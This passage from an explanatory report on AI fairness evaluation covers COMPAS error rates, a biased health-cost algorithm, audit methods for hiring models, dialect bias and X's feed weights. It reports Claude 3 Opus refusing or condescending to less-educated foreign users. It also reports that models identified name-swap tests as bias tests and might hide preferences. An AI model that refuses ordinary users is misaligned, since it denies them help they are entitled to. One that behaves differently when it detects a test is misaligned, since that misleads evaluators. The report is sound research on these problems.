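Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positives. ProPublica had based that choice on the company's own guide, which says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. When the reporters counted only high scores, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

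In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica used the likelihood ratio, which it described as independent of base rates. This is the share of reoffenders who score as higher risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders who do. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a higher-risk score was weaker evidence that a Black defendant would reoffend. This difference reflects the same conflict rather than separate proof of bias, because a label has to be stronger evidence in a group with a lower base rate to reach the same predictive value. ProPublica also inferred that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, but its own table contradicts this.

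*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in constructing the two-year dataset had raised its reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the error hardly affects the false-positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Which error matters more depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high score leads to a longer sentence. If a high score adds 12 months, a 21-percentage-point gap in false positive rates means that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a high score led to a place in a drug treatment programme, a false positive would do much less harm, and the white reoffenders whom the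 tool missed would have the stronger complaint.

ProPublica argued in its reply to the company that the score looked fair to the company's customers, mainly judges, but very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. A firm that measures fairness from its customers' point of view can overlook such defendants without acting in bad faith.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute use error rates and predictive values that count new arrests as new crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ by more than the true ones, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating the danger from Black defendants. An earlier study of a different risk score, quoted by ProPublica, raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the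 measurement of "true" reoffending. None of the three formulas can detect this, because demographic parity ignores outcomes and the other two take the recorded outcome as correct.

This is a failure of construct validity, because the metric does not measure what it is named after. The best-known example in AI comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software of a kind that US health systems apply to millions of patients. The software gives each patient a risk score, which health systems use to help decide who enters a programme of extra care for complex needs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, while from the 55th to the 96th percentile the decision depended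 partly on the patient's doctor.

The health systems used the software's prediction of each patient's cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of health needs and is available in many datasets without any cleaning. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

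An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs equally well for both groups could have passed it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, signs of illness in the patients' health records. A good general way to test construct validity is to find a second measure of the same thing, preferably one with different weaknesses, and see whether the two agree for every group. The second measure will have faults too. People who rarely see a doctor probably have some undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of illnesses may understate the needs of patients with poor access to care.

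### Equality between groups

The COMPAS formulas concern mistakes in decisions about individuals. Many AI products make no such decisions but still serve some groups better than others. Imagine a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits for 900 English speakers and 100 Welsh speakers. Its developer can keep the current version or choose one of two updates.

| Version | Correct in English | Correct in Welsh | Average over all users | Gap |
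|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 70% | 88% | 20 points |
| Update 1 | 98% | 74% | 95.6% | 24 points |
| Update 2 | 88% | 72% | 86.4% | 16 points |

An evaluator who wants the smallest gap would choose the second update, even though both groups would get better answers from the first. One who looks at the worst-served group would choose the first, because Welsh speakers get 74% of their answers right instead of 72%. The first update seems better if each person's answers affect only that person. But if the users are applying for a limited number of grants, a better-informed English speaker may take a grant that a Welsh speaker would otherwise have won. Welsh speakers could then be worse off under the first update despite getting better answers, and the gap would matter more than their accuracy.

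The worst-served group also depends on how the evaluator divides people up. A system can work well on average for women and for Black people, yet badly for Black women. Dividing people more finely reveals such failures but leaves fewer people in each group. With 20 test questions per group, a single answer moves the score by five percentage points, so a group may score lowest by chance.

Both metrics count only people who use the product. A chatbot could serve all its users equally well and still widen inequality if most of them were already well informed, or if only subscribers could use the best version. Measuring the effect on inequality requires comparing the people who gain money, time or health from a system with those who never use it or are harmed by it. The change in the Black share of patients receiving extra care is one such measure, because it shows who benefits, which average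 accuracy would not.

### Four ways to measure well-being

To assess well-being, evaluators can use a questionnaire, ask users what they want, watch what they do, or have experts judge the product. They need these methods because nobody records well-being as events that can be counted, the way police record new arrests.

Psychologists have spent decades developing questionnaires to measure well-being. In the World Health Organization's WHO-5 index, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and have found daily life interesting. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a result out of 100. Other scales cover loneliness or satisfaction with life. A scale is validated when researchers have checked that its questions give consistent results and that its scores agree with other evidence, such as a clinician's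 diagnosis. This makes it better than a question that an evaluator invents for one study. But a scale validated in one population may not work in another, such as teenagers who use companion apps. Questionnaires also miss harms that people have not noticed or have got used to. For example, someone who no longer expects friends to ring may not report feeling lonely.

Asking users what they want from the product is more direct. A platform can ask people whether they were glad of the time they spent, or which kinds of post they would like less of. The answers can correct the mistake of the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, who keeps refilling the crisps. But people can only report what they notice. Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook flattery for honesty, so asking whether they wanted honest advice would not have revealed the problem.

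Behaviour is easy to record, and firms hold a great deal of data on it. These data also avoid some of the problems of self-report, because a person who claims to read mostly serious news may click on something else. But the same action can have opposite meanings, as the angry replies to companion chatbots' farewells showed. Deleting an app takes a deliberate decision, so it is probably better evidence of what a person wants on reflection than another minute of scrolling is.

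Expert rubrics assess how a product behaves rather than how its users are doing. A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as whether a chatbot accepts a goodbye without arguing. Clinicians help write some of the rubrics used for chatbots. Evaluators can apply a rubric before a product is released, when there are no users to question, and can compare many products on the same test conversations. A rubric for sycophancy might have turned the unease of GPT-4o's expert testers into a result that was harder for OpenAI to overrule. But a good score shows only that the chatbot behaved as the experts thought it should, not that anyone is better off.

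Measures of well-being can conflict even when each is accurate. Imagine a widower who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening. His loneliness score has improved and he says he wants to continue, but an expert marks the chatbot down because it has never encouraged him to see his daughter. Some philosophers hold that well-being is feeling good, some that it is getting what one wants, and others that goods such as friendship contribute to it whether or not a person wants them. A questionnaire about mood fits the first view best, users' stated wishes the second, and the expert's rubric the third. An evaluator who uses only one of these measures favours one view of well-being over the others, perhaps without realising it.

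### Who should choose

Some parts of this work require experts. For example, it took researchers who understood health data to see that cost was a poor stand-in for need. But expertise does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Suppose that wrongly releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. A court that wants to minimise total harm should then label as high risk anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + k). A statistician can calculate this threshold but has no special authority to choose k. Chouldechova cites estimates of k that range from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold is 28% when k is 2.6 and about 6% when k is 15. The lower threshold would probably put nearly every defendant in Broward County in the high-risk group.

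The people a system affects often know about harms that experts have not considered. Rejected tenants, for example, might care less about the average error rate than about having no way to correct a mistake in their records. But consulting affected groups is harder when their interests conflict. A risk score affects both defendants and the future victims of those a court releases, but nobody knows yet who the victims will be. An organised group may also speak for its members better than for the people it has never reached.

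A representative public panel avoids some of this by choosing ordinary people at random, usually with quotas for age, sex and region, and giving them time to hear evidence and debate it. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A similar panel could decide how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to detain someone needlessly, and leave the arithmetic to statisticians. Its members have no product to sell or career to protect. But firms can ignore its conclusions, and the organisers choose the witnesses and word the questions, which can influence the result. A panel of 100 will also contain, on average, only one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so it may give little weight to a harm that falls mainly on that group.

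Legislatures can make a metric binding, and voters can remove the legislators who chose it. A legislature therefore has a better claim than a university team to settle conflicts between people's interests. But legislating a metric also makes it subject to politics, and a law can change before researchers have collected evidence about its effects. Colorado's attempt to regulate algorithmic discrimination illustrates both points.

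Different groups can take different roles. Affected groups are well placed to say what might go wrong, panels or legislators to decide how much each harm matters, and experts to test whether a metric measures that harm. An academic team that can't afford to convene a panel can at least state its value judgements and report how the result would change under different ones.

### The US dispute over bias and accuracy

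Colorado passed a law in 2024 that aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by placing obligations on developers and others, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law covered differential impact as well as differential treatment. Under the legal idea of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm and the rule never mentions race or sex.

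The federal government now treats such rules as a threat to accuracy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It says that building diversity, equity and inclusion into AI models distorts the facts. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The order applies only to government purchases, and it allows developers to build in ideological judgements that users ask for or can readily find out about.

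A second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), went further in December, saying that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs". The law firm ZwillGen called this a notable reversal, because earlier FTC guidance had treated algorithmic bias as a legal risk for companies.

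The FTC published its proposed policy in July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. It argues that consumers expect an AI system to aim for the best answer, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the agency fears that a company worried about Colorado's law might replace a correct result with one that avoids a disparate outcome. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that ordinary AI mistakes would not count as deception and that a company could protect itself by disclosing its aims prominently, but complying with a state law would not be a defence.

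The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, replied that the policy has the relationship between bias and accuracy backwards, because bias is itself a source of inaccurate output. They said that, by the FTC's reasoning, a company might be deceiving people if it fixed a tenant-screening system that approved white applicants and rejected similarly situated Black ones. They also pointed out that the proposal cites no consumer who was deceived because a company complied with such a law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejected the claim that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) had already defended disparate-impact tests as especially relevant to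 AI.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected mainly that the policy would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection would apply whichever party controlled the agency.

Whether a bias rule reduces accuracy depends on which metric it imposes and on whether the system was predicting the right thing in the first place. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, a developer could comply with a law requiring demographic parity only by making accurate predictions worse, with either many more false alarms in one group or many more missed reoffenders in the other. The federal argument is right about that kind of rule. In the health study, though, removing the disparity meant predicting illness instead of cost, which made the software better at finding sick patients.

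Accuracy cannot always determine what an AI system should produce. A picture of a medieval pope as a woman is wrong, but a user who asks for a picture of a nurse has not specified a sex. A developer could match the proportions of men and women in the present workforce, show both equally often, or leave the proportions to the training data, and none of these is the truthful choice.

The evidence that state laws have already distorted AI systems is weak. The July order attributes the altered historical pictures to how the developer trained the model, not to any state's rules. The lack of an example of a deceived consumer is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because Colorado's law had not taken effect.

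Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, and the new version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the original law in April. The FTC objects to the new version too, arguing that it could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. In August the FTC issued a separate statement on disparate impact. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the change, says in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the statement abandons the doctrine altogether.

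For outside evaluators, the immediate effect is on how firms respond to their findings. Publishing a disparity does not itself change a model's output, but a US firm may now worry about federal deception claims if it corrects the disparity and about state law if it does not.

### Publishing several metrics

When people disagree about which metric is right, an evaluator can publish several and let readers decide. Combining them into a single score requires choosing weights, and readers who see only the total cannot tell whether the ranking depends on that choice. Suppose one chatbot scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for users' well-being, and another scores 80 and 75. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the first chatbot ranks higher, by 81 to 78.5. If the two metrics count equally, the second ranks higher, by 77.5 to 75.

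Publishing more numbers creates other problems. A firm can advertise whichever one makes its system look best, as Clearview did with accuracy. False alarms also become more likely. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a system with no real faults, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Most readers will not study 20 figures, and a court or hospital must still decide whether to use the system. An evaluator can reduce these problems by naming the metrics in advance, saying which one matters most for a particular use and why, and reporting all of them whatever the results. A firm can still train its system to do well on the published metrics.

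For decision systems, the underlying counts are more useful than any selection of metrics. Four counts for each group (correct and incorrect high-risk labels, and correct and incorrect low-risk labels) are enough to calculate every fairness measure in this section's first table. Because ProPublica published its data as well as its conclusions, Chouldechova could show why the two sides disagreed, and a later researcher could find the mistake in the reoffending rate.

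## How can outsiders test an AI system for unequal treatment?

ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes because a Florida county released the scores. Outsiders rarely get records like these, so they usually have to collect their own evidence. They can send a system carefully chosen inputs, open accounts on a platform, copy what a website displays, or ask users to share what they saw.

### Paired inputs

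In a paired-input test, a researcher writes two inputs that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results. The method comes from 20th-century tests for discrimination in housing and hiring. It works better on software than on people because a program can process the second input without retaining the first.

If the results differ systematically, the marker must be the cause, but it may convey more than the researcher intended. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also suggests a person's education, income and citizenship. A tool that favors "Emily" over "Lakisha" may therefore be reacting partly to class. Using many names for each group reduces this problem but does not remove it.

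A difference can also arise by chance. Suppose a screening tool would invite 30% of applicants with one group's names and 25% of applicants with another's. A study with 100 applications per group would detect that gap only about one time in eight. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of trials they need in each group is roughly

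n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 30% and 25%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 trials per group. Halving the gap, to 30% against 27.5%, raises the number to about 5,100.

The formula assumes that the two groups' applications are unrelated. Pairing usually reduces the number of applications needed, because both applications in a pair have the same qualifications. Only pairs that receive different decisions then show which group has the advantage. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 pairs of applications to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and its decisions differed in 1,396 of them. It favored the White name in 953 of those pairs and the Black name in 443. If names made no difference, it would favor each group in about 698, and chance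 would seldom shift that number by more than 40.

The pairs also need to vary. Asking a model 1,250 times about one CV mostly shows how it treats that CV.

### Test sets with known answers

A paired test shows that a system treats two groups differently, but it often can't show which answer was right. To find that out, researchers need a labelled test set, a collection of inputs whose correct answers they know. They sort the inputs by group and compare the system's error rates across groups.

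The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, labelled them by gender and skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++.

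All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Microsoft's software misclassified about one in five of the darker-skinned women, a problem that its overall accuracy of 93.7% did not show.

The same pattern appeared among the South African members alone, so differences in photo quality between countries are unlikely to fully explain it. Because the test used official portraits, the results reveal little about how the software handles dark or blurred pictures.

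### Controlled accounts and the delivery of advertisements

If a platform won't let researchers run a labelled test set, they can open two new accounts that differ only in one trait, such as the user's stated sex, make them behave identically, and record which job advertisements each one receives. Even identical accounts will receive somewhat different content, because platforms constantly run experiments and update what they show. A good study therefore includes pairs of identical accounts to measure this background variation. Because the new accounts lack a real person's years of history, they can show that a trait affects what the platform displays, but not how much it affects what ordinary users see.

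The researcher can also open an account as an advertiser. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides who within that audience sees the ad. If mostly men see a job ad, the advertiser may have targeted men, more men may have been online, other advertisers may have outbid this one for women's attention, or the platform may have predicted that men would be more interested.

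In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) separated these explanations by buying ads themselves. They ran the ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so neither targeting nor the time of day could explain a difference in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads.

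Facebook reported viewers' gender and location but not their race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They built an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, which let them infer a viewer's race from their region.

Users could still have caused the skew, if men were the first to click on the lumber ads and the platform learned from those clicks. To test this, the researchers made some images almost completely transparent. People saw a blank picture, but software could still read the image, and the ads' delivery was skewed in much the same way as with the visible versions. Facebook's automated analysis of the image was therefore enough to change who saw the ad.

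Differences in qualifications might explain why an ad for lumber work reaches mostly men. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for this by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ by gender. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad, which qualifications could not explain. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn.

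### Scraping and donated records

Scraping suits outputs that anyone can see, such as the order in which a website lists freelance workers. A researcher might find that women appear lower on average, but this could be because they have fewer reviews or joined more recently. The researcher can adjust for whatever the page displays, but the ranking may depend on information the page doesn't show. Scraping can also expose the researcher to legal threats.

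Records donated by users show how a system treated real people. Users can install software that records what they see, such as The Markup's custom browser, or export their data and send it to researchers. But volunteers may not be typical users, and they may leave out anything embarrassing. They also differ from one another in many ways, so a gap between men's and women's records doesn't show that the platform responded to their sex.

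Researchers can run experiments on donated records by changing one feature of real messages. ShareLM, a collection of conversations that chatbot users have contributed, makes this possible for language models.

### Hiring audits that disagree

Language models are easier to audit than feeds, but the results have been surprisingly inconsistent.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,007 real US job postings, asking for a one-word decision on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, close to the 2.1-point gap that Keita and colleagues cite from a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

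Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they trained models after 2023. This is plausible, but only one model in the study is that old. Meta also released both of the study's Llama models in 2024, yet the smaller one had a 3.0-point gap and the larger one had almost none.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in newer models. They followed up a study of charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They tested whether this reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

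A study can also find no difference because it is too insensitive to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting biases of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions at 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study for hiring rankings, but not for lending or triage. They had only 12 basic profiles in each field, so the large number of requests makes the evidence look broader than it is.

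The two studies may not conflict. Both tested a version of Qwen3.5, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.0 point. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their results over five models, which could easily hide an effect of that size. In their individual ratings, Black applicants scored slightly higher, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

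The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their race. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions on average, so an auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake in one of their extra tests. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

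Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates instead of interview decisions and found an advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. They prompted each model to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A model could therefore recommend more women for interviews but suggest lower salaries for them, and an audit of only one of these decisions would miss the disparity in the other.

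The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The researchers wanted to imitate the way people often describe men and women, so a woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical". In a separate experiment with 300 CVs, they varied the wording independently of the identity details (name, title and pronouns). Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, and male identity details raised it in four. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, which might affect a woman who described herself as "technical" quite differently.

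### Dialect

Chatbot users may never mention their race or sex, but they always write in some dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. They asked three models to rate each tweet for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the African American English version less favourably, and the gap widened when they saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Side-by-side comparison did not have this effect when Vohra and Ravikiran tested names, so an audit of names can't replace an audit of dialect.

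Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the paired tweets in this collection differ in formality as well as dialect. The crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons but keep most swear words. They often deleted swear words anyway, and in more than 10% of the pairs the original contains more swearing than the standard version. A model that rates the original as ruder may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect, and showing it both tweets together could magnify the reaction.

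Researchers also disagree about whether naming the dialect in the prompt increases bias. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models showed more prejudice against dialect in a text than against a group named in the prompt. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the ratings worse, especially in side-by-side comparisons. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it contained dialect. These studies used different labels, and a model may respond differently to "Black" than to the name of a dialect.

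Harvey and colleagues propose testing whether a chatbot does its job equally well for speakers of different dialects. They generate realistic customer questions, write them in several dialects and compare the answers, which requires only black-box access. When they tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap. This result is more relevant to shoppers than how a model rates the intelligence of a tweet.

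Some of the bias may come from training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American Language, and were often lower for these texts than for equivalent ones in mainstream English. A model trained on those scores could learn the same preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six finished models and found a similar tendency. All six favored standard English when continuing text written in African American English.

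### Who gets the better answer?

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models give worse answers to people with less education or weaker English. The researchers put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. All three models answered fewer questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

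These models are now more than two years old, and few people describe their lives to a chatbot when they start a conversation. The researchers also acknowledged that the biographies, most of which a language model had written, exaggerated the traits they were meant to convey.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) instead used real requests from ShareLM and a similar collection. The researchers had a model translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, spelling and the development of ideas. An extra point on one of these qualities was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale.

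For comparison, using a model ten times larger improved the answers by only about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, raising the most influential quality from its lowest level to its highest would improve an answer by about 0.42 points, twice as much.

Part of this gap may come from the requests rather than the model, because a request that scores low for content is vague and gives any assistant less to work with. Human reviewers thought the translations mostly kept the original meaning, rating them 4.13 out of 5 on average, so some information was probably lost. The answers were also scored by an automated judge, which agreed only moderately with two people. Still, whether the cause is the model or the vaguer request, someone who asks a chatbot for help because their English is weak gets a worse answer.

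For people who don't write in English, the gap depends partly on the script. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that less widely used languages were at a greater disadvantage when they had a non-Latin script. Scores for Greek and Japanese were poor across the models.

### Do name swaps resemble real use?

Critics of paired tests object that real users and employers don't write prompts like the ones researchers use, and the evidence largely supports them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, a 2-point gap in Mistral Small's interview rates became an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o,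 Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Asking these models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, and the models never mentioned race or sex in their explanations. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results do not show whether such prompt details also affect newer models.

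Test results also depend on which marker is used to indicate the user's group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of indicating a chatbot user's age, gender or race. It tested seven models on 24 combinations of a task and one of these characteristics. Putting a name in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, produced significant differences between groups in only one combination. When users stated their group, differences appeared in 20. Real people's past conversations, the most natural marker, produced differences in nine.

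A name-swap test of a chatbot could therefore miss most of the differences that real conversations produce, and a test with explicit labels could find many that ordinary users would never experience. The conversations are also an imperfect standard, because there were only five for each group and the researchers did not control their topics, which may explain some of the differences.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They might have been hiding a preference, but they also ranked candidates equally when the applications differed only in a hobby, and equal candidates should be ranked equally. The researchers therefore also used applications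 of varying quality, balanced so that each group had equally strong candidates overall. With these applications, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

Paired inputs are still useful. Real CVs carry names, so swapping them is realistic in hiring. The rest of the prompt is artificial, so an auditor who can get an employer's actual instructions and job descriptions should use them. For a chatbot, it is better to test several markers, including dialect and real conversations, and report the result for each.

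### Fairness without a single use

The other objection is that a general-purpose model has no single use in which to measure fairness. A rule that suits hiring may make no sense for writing poems, and a change that helps in one use can do harm in another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can no longer produce racist language and so might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

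Raman and colleagues accept that nobody can set one fairness target for such a model. They recommend that model suppliers disclose which businesses use their models, and that those businesses disclose what they use the models for, how they personalise answers and which groups their users belong to. Evaluators can then look for unfairness in the model, in the product or organisation that uses it, and in society. Artificial tests such as name swaps are useful for diagnosing a model, but Raman and colleagues think evaluations of real harm should rest mainly on real data.

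The objection is therefore strongest against a single fairness score for a model and has little force against an audit of a product with a specific purpose. Rufus helps people shop, so Harvey and colleagues could test whether it helped speakers of different dialects equally well without deciding what fairness means for every other use of the underlying model.

The underlying model is also worth testing, because if many employers build their screening tools on it, an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected by all of them. Human recruiters with different prejudices would be less likely to make the same mistake. Someone auditing one employer's tool could find a gap of two percentage points and call it minor without noticing that other employers' tools reject the same people. To find that out, an evaluator would need to know which employers use the model, information that Raman and colleagues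 want companies to disclose.

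## Do feeds ranked for engagement serve their users?

A social media feed can treat every group of users equally and still show all of them posts they would rather not see. Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the over-attentive party host explains how ranking this way could raise a firm's metrics while leaving users worse off. Outsiders have tested this possibility on real feeds, first by asking people about the posts and later by changing the order in which posts appear.

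### From predictions to a ranking

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its main "For You" feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains how it works. For each user and post, a model makes about sixty predictions, such as the probability that this user will like the post, open its link, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction p by a weight w and adds up the results:

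score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The table applies four of the August weights to invented predictions for one user and two posts.

| Prediction | Weight | Photo of a friend's garden | Insult aimed at a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10%, adding 0.05 | 4%, adding 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, adding 0.05 | 6%, adding 0.30 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds, adding 0.08 | 30 seconds, adding 0.12 |
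| Report | −234 | 0.01%, subtracting 0.02 | 0.03%, subtracting 0.07 |
| Score | | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The insult ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. Most of its score comes from the predicted chance that the user will reply, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, so people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that a single report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight would hardly affect the ranking. After adding up the score, the software makes further adjustments, such as a 25% cut for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

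X also changes the weights often. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December. An audit therefore describes the feed only as it was at the time. The weights alone also don't show which posts people see or whether they are glad to see them. To learn either, an outsider needs a second ranking to compare with the first.

### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

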